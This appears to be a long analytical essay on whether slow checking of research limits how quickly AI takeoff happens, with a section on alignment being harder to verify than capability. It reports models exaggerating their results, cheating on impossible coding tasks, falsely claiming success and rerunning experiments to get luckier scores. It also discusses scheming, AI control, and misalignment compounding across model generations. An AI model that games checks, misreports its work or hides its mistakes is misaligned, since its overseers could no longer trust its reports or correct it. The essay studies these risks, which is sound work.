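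Progress on benchmarks is a poor guide to progress on tasks that are hard to check, because a benchmark has to be easy to measure and developers can improve whatever they can measure. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found that AI progress sped up after the first reasoning models appeared in 2024, but cautions that there may not have been the same speedup on tasks whose answers are hard to check. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, a model with very high scores on programming and mathematics, describes it as "far from substituting" for the company's research scientists and engineers.

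These results make premise 5 doubtful for tactical judgment. AI systems are improving at it quickly, they have plenty of experiments to learn from, and labs can check whether the systems have overtaken people. For strategic judgment, the premise fits the evidence up to December 2026, but that evidence comes mainly from small tests of agreement with people. It can't show that AI systems will stay weak at strategic judgment for many years, and a fast takeoff might need only one generation of models that overcomes this weakness.

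An AI judge that only matched people could also remove the limit that human review puts on research. A lab could run thousands of copies and have every proposal judged within minutes. The copies would share one another's mistakes, so running more of them wouldn't make the judging more accurate, but the lab would no longer have to wait for its reviewers.

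## From slow checking to slow takeoff

If AI judges never become good enough to replace human reviewers, AI companies will have to wait for people to check their results. How much this would slow takeoff depends on how much of research consists of checking and whether a lab's capacity to check grows as its AI systems improve. Simple models show how much each factor matters. Measurements from 2026 are incomplete but give some idea of how close the leading labs are to a bottleneck.

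### Amdahl's law

Amdahl's law, which takes its name from the computer scientist Gene Amdahl, is the rule that speeding up part of a process cannot raise total speed beyond the limit set by the part left unchanged. Let $f$ be the share of research time that goes into judging, $j$ the factor by which judging gets faster, and $s$ the factor by which everything else does. The total speedup is

$$S = \frac{1}{\dfrac{f}{j} + \dfrac{1-f}{s}}.$$

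Suppose that judging takes 20% of research time and that everything else becomes 50 times faster. A project that used to take 100 days now takes 20 days of judging and 1.6 days of other work, so the total speedup is about 4.6. If judging also becomes 5 times faster, the project takes 5.6 days and the speedup is about 18. The result depends heavily on the share of time that judging takes:

| Share of time spent judging | Speedup if judging gets no faster | Speedup if judging gets 5 times faster | Limit if judging gets no faster |
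|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14.5 | 34 | 20 |
| 10% | 8.5 | 26 | 10 |
| 20% | 4.6 | 18 | 5 |
| 40% | 2.4 | 11 | 2.5 |

The speedup in the 20% case is limited to 5 because researchers who used to spend a fifth of their time on judging can spend all of it on judging once agents do the rest, so the lab gets five times as much judging. Near that limit, better agents add little. Making the other work 500 times faster rather than 50 raises the total speedup only from 4.6 to just under 5, while making judging twice as fast instead raises it to 8.6.

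A speedup of 4.6 would fit ten years of AI progress into about 26 months. That is much slower than an explosion within weeks, but few people would call it slow. For slow judging alone to keep the speedup below 2, judging would have to take about half of all research time. Anthropic estimates that setting directions is a single-digit percentage of the work. If judging consisted only of that, the speedup could be more than ten, but judging also includes interpreting results and deciding what to scale up.

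Applying Amdahl's law here means assuming that each project needs as much judging as before. But a project could need more if agents produce many more proposals for it, or less if a lab that is short of reviewers drops the checks that rarely change a decision.

### When better AI speeds up research again

Amdahl's law describes a single jump in speed and leaves out the feedback from better AI systems to faster research. According to Forethought's 2025 report, this feedback produces a software intelligence explosion if software efficiency doubles more than once each time research input doubles.

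Doubling software efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. Progress speeds up if doubling the research input in this way produces more than one further doubling of efficiency, and slows down if it produces less than one. Forethought concluded that the efficiency of language models had been doubling about every six months, both in training and in use. If we assume for illustration that research input doubled every year over the same period, efficiency doubled twice for each doubling of input, well above the threshold of one.

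This condition assumes that extra AI researchers add to useful research in proportion to their number. If a lab can build only on results it has checked, the limit is its checking capacity. Let $A$ be software efficiency and $R$ the amount of research that the lab can check each month. The growth rate of $A$ is proportional to $R$, but it falls as the remaining ideas get harder to find:

$$\frac{\dot A}{A} = k\,R\,A^{-b}.$$

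Here $k$ is a constant, and $b$ plays the same role as $\beta$ in Ord's equation. To keep the growth rate steady while $A$ doubles, the lab must multiply $R$ by $2^b$. One doubling of $R$ therefore supports $1/b$ doublings of $A$. In the illustration above, with two doublings of software per doubling of input, $b$ is 0.5.

Now suppose that checking capacity grows with software efficiency, so that $R = A^v$. Substituting this into the equation gives

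$$\frac{\dot A}{A} = k\,A^{\,v-b}.$$

Growth accelerates only if $v$ is greater than $b$. If the two are equal, growth is exponential, and if $v$ is smaller, growth slows down. Forethought's condition is the special case in which $v = 1$. In general, each doubling takes $2^{\,b-v}$ times as long as the one before. The next table assumes that $b$ is 0.5 and that the first doubling takes six months:

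| $v$ | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (a fixed number of human reviewers) | 41% longer | 37 years |
| 0.25 | 19% longer | 12 years |
| 0.5 | the same | 5 years |
| 0.75 | 16% shorter | 2.6 years |
| 1 (checking grows in step with efficiency) | 29% shorter | 1.7 years |

In this model, whether ten doublings, roughly a thousandfold gain, take decades or less than two years depends entirely on how checking capacity changes as AI improves. Producing more proposals doesn't help much, because the gains from picking the best of a larger pool with the same judge diminish rapidly.

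With a fixed staff of human reviewers, $v$ is 0, and growth slows for any positive $b$ but doesn't stop. If a company instead hires enough reviewers to double their number every two years, and $b$ is 0.5, software efficiency eventually doubles every year.

Automation could still bring a burst of progress before the slowdown. Suppose agents raise a lab's checked research 4.6-fold, as in the Amdahl example, and its checking capacity then stays fixed. Efficiency, which had been doubling every six months, at first grows 4.6 times as fast, but its growth slows as ideas get harder to find. With $b$ at 0.5, the growth rate returns to its old level after about 14 months. By then efficiency has risen about 21-fold, which would have taken more than two years at the old pace.

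The value of $v$ probably differs between kinds of checking. AI judges could bring it close to 1, because doubling efficiency lets a lab run twice as many of them on the same chips. This works only if the judges are good enough, and the evidence that they are is much better for small experiments than for choosing research directions. Where people must do a fixed part of each check, $v$ can start high and then fall towards 0. If their part initially takes a tenth of the checking time, capacity can grow at most tenfold, by Amdahl's law.

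### Long checks and scarce checks

Checking can slow research because a lab can do only a few checks, or because each check takes a long time. The model above covers the first case. In the second, a lab with plenty of reviewers and chips can run many checks in parallel, but it still has to wait for each result before building on it.

Ord describes a toy model that the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1985. In the model, AI systems take two years to double the speed of computers. The faster computers then run the same AI systems twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on, until speed becomes infinite after four years.

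Suppose that three months of the first doubling consist of a check that never gets any faster. The first ten doublings then take about six years instead of just under four, and speed never becomes infinite. But the later doublings each take barely more than three months, so speed then rises about 16-fold every year. The model leaves out the growing difficulty of new ideas, so the figures aren't a forecast, but they show that progress can be extremely fast even with a three-month wait in every generation. Long checks alone would make takeoff slow only if they took years or if each generation brought only a small gain.

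### Can research labour replace computing power?

Many checks in AI research are experiments, so checking capacity depends on computing power as well as people. If AI systems supplied almost unlimited research labour but the number of chips stayed the same, labs might use the extra labour to choose and design their experiments better. The opposing view is that ideas eventually have to pass large experiments, however carefully researchers choose which experiments to run.

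Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to settle this with a standard model from economics. If computing power $K$ and labour $L$ start out equally important, the useful research effort is

$$F = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}K^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}} + \tfrac{1}{2}L^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}.$$

The elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$, measures how easily one input can replace the other. If $\sigma$ is above 1, extra labour can make up for a shortage of chips. If it is below 1, the shortage eventually limits research no matter how much labour there is. Whitfill and Wu show that in this case a software intelligence explosion requires new ideas to become easier to find as AI improves. They consider this fairly implausible, because even a constant number of human researchers would then produce an explosion.

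The two estimates of $\sigma$ lead to opposite conclusions. In the model that treats all research computing alike, $\sigma$ is 2.58. With that value and equal starting shares, a hundred times as much labour would raise research effort about 35-fold. In the model that counts how many experiments a lab can run near the size of its largest models, $\sigma$ is −0.10. A negative value is impossible in theory, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If $\sigma$ were zero, extra labour would achieve nothing without more large experiments.

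The estimates differ because two prices moved in opposite directions. Computing became much cheaper relative to wages, and labs spent a growing share of their research budgets on it, as one would expect if it could replace labour. But leading models grew so quickly that a single experiment near their size became more expensive relative to wages, so the same shift in spending is also consistent with labs being unable to do without such experiments.

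Neither estimate is reliable. The data consist of 27 yearly observations from four companies. Whitfill and Wu also had to assume that every company always used a third as much computing for research as for training, a ratio that comes from a news report about OpenAI in 2024. They warn that this assumption could badly distort the second estimate in particular.

The distinction between the two models is still useful for the verification argument. Forethought expects better algorithms to make experiments use less compute, which would let a lab run more of them on the same chips. This is true of experiments that stay the same size, but a lab can also use the better algorithms to train a more capable leading model, and an experiment near that model's scale takes as large a share of the lab's chips as before. In the feedback model, $v$ can be close to 1 for small experiments but is 0 for full-scale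 ones.

Labs can avoid this limit if small experiments predict the results of large ones. A lab that learns as much from an experiment a thousandth of the size can run a thousand times as many. Whitfill and Wu point out that a fixed advantage like this doesn't change the conditions for an intelligence explosion. But if AI systems kept getting better at predicting the results of large experiments from small ones, checking capacity would grow as AI improved.

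### Insights that come one at a time

In *The Novelty Bottleneck*, Liang (2026) argues for a limit that more chips would not remove. Liang's model divides a task into many small decisions, some of them "novel", meaning that an AI agent can't predict what the person in charge wants. People have to settle the novel decisions, check the agent's output, correct its errors and divide the task into pieces, and the effort for each grows in proportion to the size of the task. Better agents reduce the human effort per decision, but a project twice as large still takes people twice as long.

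Liang simulated an ordinary agent and a much more capable one on tasks in which 30% of the decisions were novel. The more capable agent cut human effort by more than half, but effort still grew in proportion to the size of the task. Liang acknowledges building this pattern into the model, so the simulations can't confirm it. Liang also says that automatic tests and proofs could almost eliminate the work of checking, and that effort could stop growing in proportion to the task if the agent learned as it worked.

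Liang probably underestimates how much reliable agents would help. Suppose a person checks an agent's work often enough to have an 80% chance of finding no mistake since the last check. By Liang's formula, the person must check every 22 steps if the agent gets 99% of steps right, and every 223 steps if it gets 99.9% right. This tenfold fall in errors lets the same reviewers cover about ten times as much work, whereas Liang concludes that better agents reduce the need for checks only slowly. A fixed number of reviewers could therefore support growing output as long as agents kept becoming more reliable at that work.

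Liang's claim about insight is more relevant to takeoff. Researchers often need to understand why one idea worked before they can have the next, so they have to make some discoveries in sequence. A million agents can try a million settings at once, but they can't use the result of an experiment before it has been run. If 90% of scientific work is routine and 10% is insight, Amdahl's law limits the speedup from extra agents to a factor of ten. Liang uses this limit to explain the prediction by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that AI could fit a century of progress in biology into five to ten years.

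The limit applies to adding agents, not to making each one think faster. Liang accepts that an AI system thinking 100 times faster than a person could have a year's worth of insights in a few days. The need for insights to come one after another therefore slows takeoff in calendar time only if AI systems can't have those insights, or if each one depends on the result of a slow experiment. Ten successive discoveries that each needed a one-month training run to check would take at least ten months, however fast the researchers thought.

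### What METR found at Anthropic

METR's November assessment of Anthropic is the best public evidence on how much AI has accelerated AI research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff worked at the company for eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data. Their main public measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

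Since October 2025, the index for Anthropic's models has risen 1.9 times as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. When METR included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4. METR suggests two possible reasons for the difference: Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

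METR says its estimate that AI accounts for 80% of the acceleration is substantially uncertain, but it is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It also reports that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help, although Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life".

The index measures performance on well-specified tasks, and METR is unsure how closely it tracks wider abilities. The verification argument is compatible with fast progress on such tasks, so a doubling of the rate of improvement on them is weak evidence against the argument. The acceleration does show that a lab can speed up considerably while people still do most of the judging. But a twofold speedup is well below the fivefold limit in the Amdahl example, so a bottleneck could still appear later.

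METR saw no sign of a bottleneck, but Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. METR's companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), found it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed an early-warning threshold for automated research by mid-July.

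### How much faster are the researchers?

Twice the progress implies a much larger speedup for the researchers themselves, according to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. Her argument has four steps:

1. AI progress comes from better software and from more training compute. If compute grows no faster than before, software has to improve roughly 2 to 3 times as fast to double overall progress.
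2. Software progress needs both researchers and computing power for experiments. If the two are equally important, the speedup of research labour has to be the square of the speedup in software, or about 4 to 9 times.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so after several months the required speedup is higher, perhaps 10 times.
4. This roughly matches informal reports from Anthropic's staff, who put their own speedup at about 12 times.

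Cotra's estimate is a useful test of the verification argument. By Amdahl's law, a tenfold speedup is possible only if the work that AI has not accelerated originally took at most 10% of researchers' time. If judging took 20% and AI had not accelerated it, researchers could be at most 5 times faster. If Cotra is right, either judging took less than 20% of their time or AI has already made it faster.

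Other estimates are lower. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) attributes part of the acceleration to computing power for experiments, which a company has a strong reason to increase when its researchers become more productive. This computing power is separate from the training compute that METR ruled out. Tadepalli calculates that allowing for it reduces AI's share of the acceleration to less than half. He uses a model by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which software progress is proportional to $L^{0.55}K^{0.45}$, where $L$ is research labour and $K$ is computing power for research. To make software improve 2.5 times as fast with labour alone, a lab needs about 5.3 times as much labour. If computing power grows in step, the lab needs only 2.5 times as much labour, and up to 40% of the original work could still go at its old speed.

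Code output gives another estimate. Anthropic's engineers now merge about 8 times as much code per day as they did before AI. In July 2026, Thomas Kwa of METR calculated that if coding used to take half of researchers' time, this increase makes them about $8^{0.5} \approx 2.8$ times as productive. If AI speeds up routine code more than important code, the figure is between 2.3 and 2.7. Both calculations assume that the code is as good and as concise as before, and that AI gives no help with other work. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argues that even a fourfold speedup from Anthropic's models is very unlikely.

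The reports from staff only weakly support the highest figure. Liang describes a 2025 experiment by METR in which AI tools made 16 experienced programmers 19% slower, although the programmers believed they were 20% faster. Tools have improved a lot since then, but people may be no better at estimating their own speed. The evidence is therefore consistent with speedups from a little over 2 times to about 10 times, and that range is too wide to show whether judging has already become the main limit.

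Cotra also points out that if the acceleration compounds, extrapolating the trend leads to superintelligence within a year. It will compound only if checking keeps up, which in the feedback model means that $v$ stays above $b$. One year of faster progress isn't enough to establish that the acceleration is compounding, because a single jump in speed would look much the same as compounding at first.

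### OpenAI's figures and Naam's objection

In November, OpenAI published measurements of how much its researchers use agents, how many experiments they run and how much code they change. According to Udinmwen, the heaviest users spend up to $23,000 a day on coding agents. But OpenAI had cautioned in September that overall progress probably wouldn't keep pace with the growth in code and experiments, because research has many potential bottlenecks. Amdahl's law leads to the same expectation.

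Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses data from OpenAI and Google to argue that popular forecasts greatly exaggerate what AI can do in real research. He compares the length of task that agents complete with 80% reliability inside the companies with the length that benchmark trends imply. For the same models, the benchmark-based estimates are 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. For the best models available on September 1, benchmarks imply tasks of 26.7 hours, while Naam's ratios imply internal figures of about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google. He also finds that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts predicted.

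Naam's explanation is that benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks because a program has to grade them, while real work is messier. This fits the verification argument, which predicts a gap between tasks that are easy to check and the rest. But real tasks differ from benchmark tasks in other ways too. Some may be impossible, an objection Naam discusses, and others may depend on knowledge that only the company's staff have.

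When work can be checked quickly, requiring 80% reliability also makes agents look less useful than they are. Suppose a researcher gives an agent a three-hour task and the agent succeeds 46% of the time, OpenAI's figure for tasks of two to four hours. Before counting the time spent checking, each attempt saves about 1.4 hours of work on average. If a test shows within a minute whether the attempt succeeded, the researcher keeps nearly all of that gain. If checking takes an hour, the gain shrinks to a little over 20 minutes, and if it takes an hour and a half, the researcher would have been better off doing the task alone. The low reliability that Naam emphasizes therefore slows research mainly where checking is slow.

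Naam's data and METR's don't contradict each other. METR measured how quickly one company's models are improving on well-specified tasks, while Naam compares forecasts with how well other companies' agents perform in daily work. Naam has little data on Anthropic, and he criticizes the company for publishing less than OpenAI does.

### Waiting for human review

If checking is becoming a bottleneck, finished work should be piling up for review. Programming is a good test case because agents already write most of the code at leading labs. Anthropic says engineers direct and review the code instead of typing it. It also warns that the eightfold rise in code almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures quantity, not quality.

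An engineer who used to spend 10% of the week reading colleagues' code would need 80% of the week to read eight times as much at the same speed, and the whole week to read ten times as much. Anthropic's engineers must therefore be reviewing faster, reading less carefully, spending much more of their time on review or leaving some of it to AI.

Automatic tests replace only part of this work. METR's *Notes* summarize a March 2026 study of code changes that recent AI agents wrote for SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems. The changes had passed the tests, but the software's maintainers would have rejected roughly half of them. Reviewers would therefore have to read about two changes for every one they could accept.

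Surveys that Liang cites suggest that faster coding doesn't automatically speed up whole projects. In 2025 data on more than 10,000 programmers, they wrote more code with AI, but their companies didn't deliver software measurably faster. These figures come from older tools, and review is only one possible cause of delay. Liang models another, the effort of fitting everyone's work together. In that model, agents that cut the human work on a project to a tenth reduce its total duration by only 45%, even with the best team size.

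A review bottleneck can also appear quite suddenly. Suppose that a team can review 20 changes a week and that both arrivals and review times vary at random. In the standard model of such a queue, the average time from submission to decision is

$$W = \frac{1}{20 - a}\ \text{weeks},$$

where $a$ is the number of changes that arrive each week. With 10 arrivals, a change waits half a working day on average. With 18 it takes half a week, and with 19 a full week. Above 20, the queue grows without limit. A lab could nearly double its output with little sign of trouble and then run into long delays after a further small increase. For this reason, the smooth acceleration that METR observed in the past year says little about whether review will hold up the next one.

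A lab with a growing backlog of work to review can hire more reviewers, have AI systems do more of the reviewing, or spend less time on each review. Hiring is slow, and competition makes the other two options tempting. A shortage of reviewers therefore guarantees a slow takeoff only if the lab is willing to wait for human review.

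## What if capabilities are easier to check than alignment?

The verification argument treats AI research as a single activity. But some of it aims to make systems more capable, and some aims to make them aligned, meaning that they pursue the goals their developers intended, even in situations that nobody tested. If alignment is much harder to check, the premises that seem to promise a slow takeoff could instead lead to fast capability progress while safety research falls behind. The argument for this has five steps:

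1. A self-improvement loop keeps the changes that raise its scores.
2. Scores usually show whether a system has become more capable, but often don't show whether it has become less aligned.
3. Changes that damage alignment can therefore get through, and later generations can inherit the damage.
4. AI systems will also produce safety research that looks right but is wrong, and people will often fail to notice.
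5. Developers can keep building more capable systems without solving these problems.

In the earlier example of Amdahl's law, judging took 20% of research time and research as a whole became 4.6 times faster. If judging took 60% of the time in alignment research, that research would become only 1.6 times faster.

### Why alignment is harder to measure

In *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure*, Holden Karnofsky wishes AI safety research were like car safety research, where companies crash test cars and get a fairly good idea of how safe they are. A developer can't run the equivalent test on an AI system that might cause a catastrophe, because giving it the chance to cause one would be dangerous.

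*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) develops this point. Alignment researchers have to measure proxies, such as a model's answers on honesty tests or the behaviour of weaker models, and then judge what the results imply about a more capable system. People may consistently get this judgement wrong. Physicists believed that light travelled through a medium called the aether until experiments corrected them. In alignment, the correction might come only after a developer has deployed a dangerous system.

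Tests can also miss rare failures. If a model does something seriously harmful once in 10,000 tasks, a test of 1,000 tasks has about a 10% chance of catching it. If copies of the model then perform ten million tasks a day, they will do it about 1,000 times a day. A larger test would help only if its tasks resembled the real ones and the model behaved the same way on both. Capability research rarely has this problem, because a skill that a model shows once in 10,000 attempts usually adds little to the model's usefulness.

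The second step of the argument is therefore plausible, but capabilities work isn't always easier to check, because in both fields it is hard to tell whether a research direction is a good one. The safety researchers in *TASTE* barely agreed on which proposals were better, and no comparable test shows that capability researchers would agree more.

### Flaws that lower no score

In its June 2026 essay, Anthropic warns that the rare misalignment in today's models could compound as models build their successors, becoming more frequent and less understood. Selecting models by score would not prevent this and could make it worse.

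Suppose a lab considers 1,000 changes to its training process, and 20 of them make the next model slightly more likely to hide its mistakes. The lab accepts 10% of the other 980, or 98. If hiding mistakes has no effect on the model's scores, the lab also accepts 10% of the flawed changes, or two. But if hiding mistakes raises the scores, the lab might accept 30%, or six. Flawed changes would then make up about 6% of what the lab adopts, although they were only 2% of the proposals.

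Some evidence supports the second case. In *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (Redwood Research, April 2026), Ryan Greenblatt reports that Claude models often exaggerated what they had achieved, especially on work that was hard to check. When other AI systems reviewed the work, runs that cheated could look better while accomplishing less. Greenblatt suspects that training rewarded this behaviour because grading was poor on hard-to-check tasks. His account rests mainly on his own use of two models for unusually difficult tasks, so it doesn't show how common the problem was.

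A successor doesn't automatically inherit such flaws. If a lab trains it from random weights, the old model's flaws can reach it only indirectly, such as through training data that the old model wrote, grades that it gave or code that it changed. These routes are becoming more important. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its codebase. But a lab that knows what flaw to look for can test each new model for it, however it got there. The third step is therefore a real possibility, but Anthropic doesn't estimate how likely it is.

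### Safety research that only looks right

John Wentworth's *The Case Against AI Control Research* (2025) describes how a developer could lose control even if its AI systems never tried to deceive anyone. AI control research studies how to prevent harm from systems that deliberately work against their developers. Wentworth thinks a greater danger is "slop", meaning poor work that looks fine at first glance.

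In his main scenario, a lab builds a system with roughly human research ability and asks it how to align a superintelligence. The answer seems convincing, and the lab can't test it without building the superintelligence. So the lab adopts the answer, speeds up self-improvement and discovers too late that the answer was wrong. Asking the system to criticize its own proposal may not help, because finding arguments that convince a particular group of researchers is easier than solving the problem.

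Even correct studies can lead to a wrong conclusion. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each provide evidence that a new system isn't scheming, or secretly pursuing goals of its own. Suppose the lab starts with a 50% probability of scheming, and each result is twice as likely if the system isn't scheming as if it is. The probability falls to about 0.1% if the papers are independent, but only to 33% if they all depend on the same doubtful assumption and together provide only as much evidence as one paper. AI researchers with the same weights and training data are especially likely to share assumptions.

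A gradual approach might avoid Wentworth's scenario. Each system would only have to help align a slightly more capable one, so the lab could test its methods on systems close to those it already understood. Wentworth replies that each generation must also get the next one to do good alignment research, so the lab has to solve the problem repeatedly.

Buck Shlegeris, a leading proponent of control research, replied that preventing sabotage by AI systems still deserves a substantial share of safety work. His reply is about research priorities and doesn't show that people would notice bad safety research. Greenblatt largely shares Wentworth's concern but is more optimistic that some employees at AI companies would notice the problem and that there are ways to reduce it.

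### Agents that reduced ten alignment failures

The best evidence against the argument comes from Chen, Wen and Kirchner's *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026). They asked AI agents to find training methods that reduced each of ten kinds of misbehaviour in small open models. Researchers already had benchmarks for all ten.

Five agents, all running Claude Opus 4.8, worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. An agent proposed a method and wrote a short paper about it before seeing any results. An AI monitor then checked the code and rejected methods that used test data or imitated a stronger model. If the method passed, the agent trained the target model for about 30 minutes on one GPU. A separate program scored the model on three to five safety benchmarks and disqualified methods that significantly damaged its mathematics, general knowledge or ability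 to follow instructions.

A method's score on each benchmark was the share of the gap to a perfect result that it closed, similar to the performance gap recovered in Anthropic's weak-supervision experiment. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these scores, which is harder to game than an ordinary average. If a method closes 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and 10% on a third, the ordinary average is 63% but the geometric mean is 43%, and the geometric mean would be zero if the method made no progress on the third.

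The first version of the paper, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, gives these results for the best methods:

| Failure | What the model does wrong | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a stand-in for the real goal | 96% |
| Deception | States what it knows to be false under pressure | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in data | 79% |
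| Jailbreaks | Complies with disguised harmful requests | 67% |
| Social bias | Treats people differently by demographic group | 60% |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or misuses personal information | 57% |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful or covert actions to gain an advantage | 41% |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source doesn't support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know | 39% |
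| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief | 26% |

For all ten failures, the top method improved results both on the benchmarks that the agents had optimized and on one they had never seen. Selected methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. They also reduced nearly all the failures in Petri, an automated audit that tries to provoke bad behaviour over several turns of conversation. But when agents optimized only one benchmark, the improvement did not generalize.

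For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety each spent up to eight hours developing ideas for seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favored the agents, because the researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts. Anthropic says in its summary that the agents closed 85% of the gap on deception and the researchers 20%, but the 20% is for the average human idea, and the best one closed at least half the gap.

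A more informative result about judgment is that the agents did no better when they started from a researcher's idea than when they chose their own direction. Human guidance therefore seems to add little once a good set of benchmarks exists. Cheating was less of a problem than in the weak-supervision experiment. The researchers found it in 39 of 1,601 attempts, and in most of those the agent reran the same method hoping for a luckier score.

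Chen, Wen and Kirchner also tested whether a model could align a slightly more capable one. Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 and closed 65% of the safety gap in about 60 hours. The released version, which went through Anthropic's full alignment training, closed 72%. But the early version had already received some alignment training, and Sonnet 5 was optimizing for the same audit that measured its success.

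### How much of alignment can a benchmark measure?

These results refute the claim that alignment research in general is too hard to check. But they cover only failures that researchers had already recognized and learned to measure, a limit reflected in the phrase "well-characterized" in the revised title. Chen, Wen and Kirchner point out that agents have nothing to optimize when a failure is new, or was too minor in earlier models for anyone to build a benchmark for it.

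They also expect alignment to improve more slowly than capability if serious failures appear only during long tasks. An agent could run 144 of their half-hour training experiments in the time it takes to observe one three-day task. Running the long tests in parallel wouldn't shorten the wait for each result.

The measurable share can grow. Chen, Wen and Kirchner suggest building tools that turn a few examples of a new failure into a realistic test. Agents could then work on that failure as they did on the first ten. But somebody has to discover the failure first. Benchmarks probably cover much of the misbehaviour that users encounter today, but much less of what could go wrong with systems far more capable than any researchers have tested.

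### A bottleneck that developers can skip

A bottleneck is binding if progress can't continue until someone deals with it. Checking capabilities is at least partly binding. A developer who can't tell good training methods from bad ones will adopt many bad ones, and its models will improve slowly or not at all. Checking safety is different, because a developer who can't tell whether a more capable model is safe can still use it to build the next one.

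Premise 1 of the verification argument, that each generation must reliably judge the next, is therefore much weaker for alignment. Safe progress requires reliable judging, but progress can continue without it. Suppose building a generation takes six months and checking its safety takes another three. In three years, a developer who does the checks produces four generations, while a rival who skips them produces six.

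Safety reviews already lag behind the use of models. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that automated research by Claude Opus 4.6 posed little risk of catastrophe, and found that the argument didn't adequately support its conclusion. The review appeared in May, when the model had been in use for months. People had been using the model despite a gap in the safety argument, though the gap doesn't show that the model was dangerous.

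Companies can commit to thresholds, but deciding whether one has been reached also requires judgment. Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for AI that doubles the pace of capability progress. Anthropic said in a November filing that it might soon reach this threshold, while Cotra thinks METR's evidence shows that it already has. Anthropic also wrote the policy and can revise it.

The difficulty of checking safety would slow takeoff only if developers chose to wait or governments made them. Anthropic says it would expect to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same, but that stopping alone would mainly change which company is ahead. Compliance with an agreement would also be hard to verify, because training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes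 that companies publish how much of their AI research is done by AI, how well they oversee their agents and how they divide up their computing power. These figures could help outsiders monitor a slowdown, but they wouldn't show whether a particular model was aligned.

### Would untrustworthy systems sell?

The main objection to the fifth step is that developers can't really skip these checks, because nobody wants an AI system they can't trust. If a company's agents hide their mistakes, it will struggle to use those agents for capability research too. *Anti-Slop Interventions?*, Abram Demski's response to Wentworth, suggests that slop gives capability and alignment researchers a common interest. If so, commercial pressure would keep developers from bypassing the bottleneck, and solving it would also benefit safety research.

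This is probably right about faults that customers notice. Greenblatt gave a 70% chance that the misbehaviour he saw would fall greatly within a year on comparable tasks, or at least stop being a leading obstacle to using the models. But he thought similar problems were very likely to persist on tasks where experts disagree and no program can check the answer. How much safety research benefits depends on how companies solve the problem for capability research:

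| Solution for capability research | Effect on safety research, according to Greenblatt |
|---|---|
| Better training data for tasks that are fairly easy to check | Possibly little improvement on hard-to-check work |
| Agents that are extremely good at improving easy metrics | No help with hard-to-check work |
| Better oversight of tasks on which people mostly agree | Helps with some safety research |
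| Training methods that generalize to hard-to-check work | Mostly or fully solves the problem, unless the systems are scheming |

Untrustworthy systems can also be useful. Bowkis and colleagues cite company tests in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success on 29%. Models behave worse on impossible tasks than on ordinary ones, and both models were still useful enough to sell. A customer whose software fails can complain or switch to another supplier, which gives the developer a reason to fix the fault. That incentive is much weaker for flaws that appear only in rare situations or in systems that don't exist yet.
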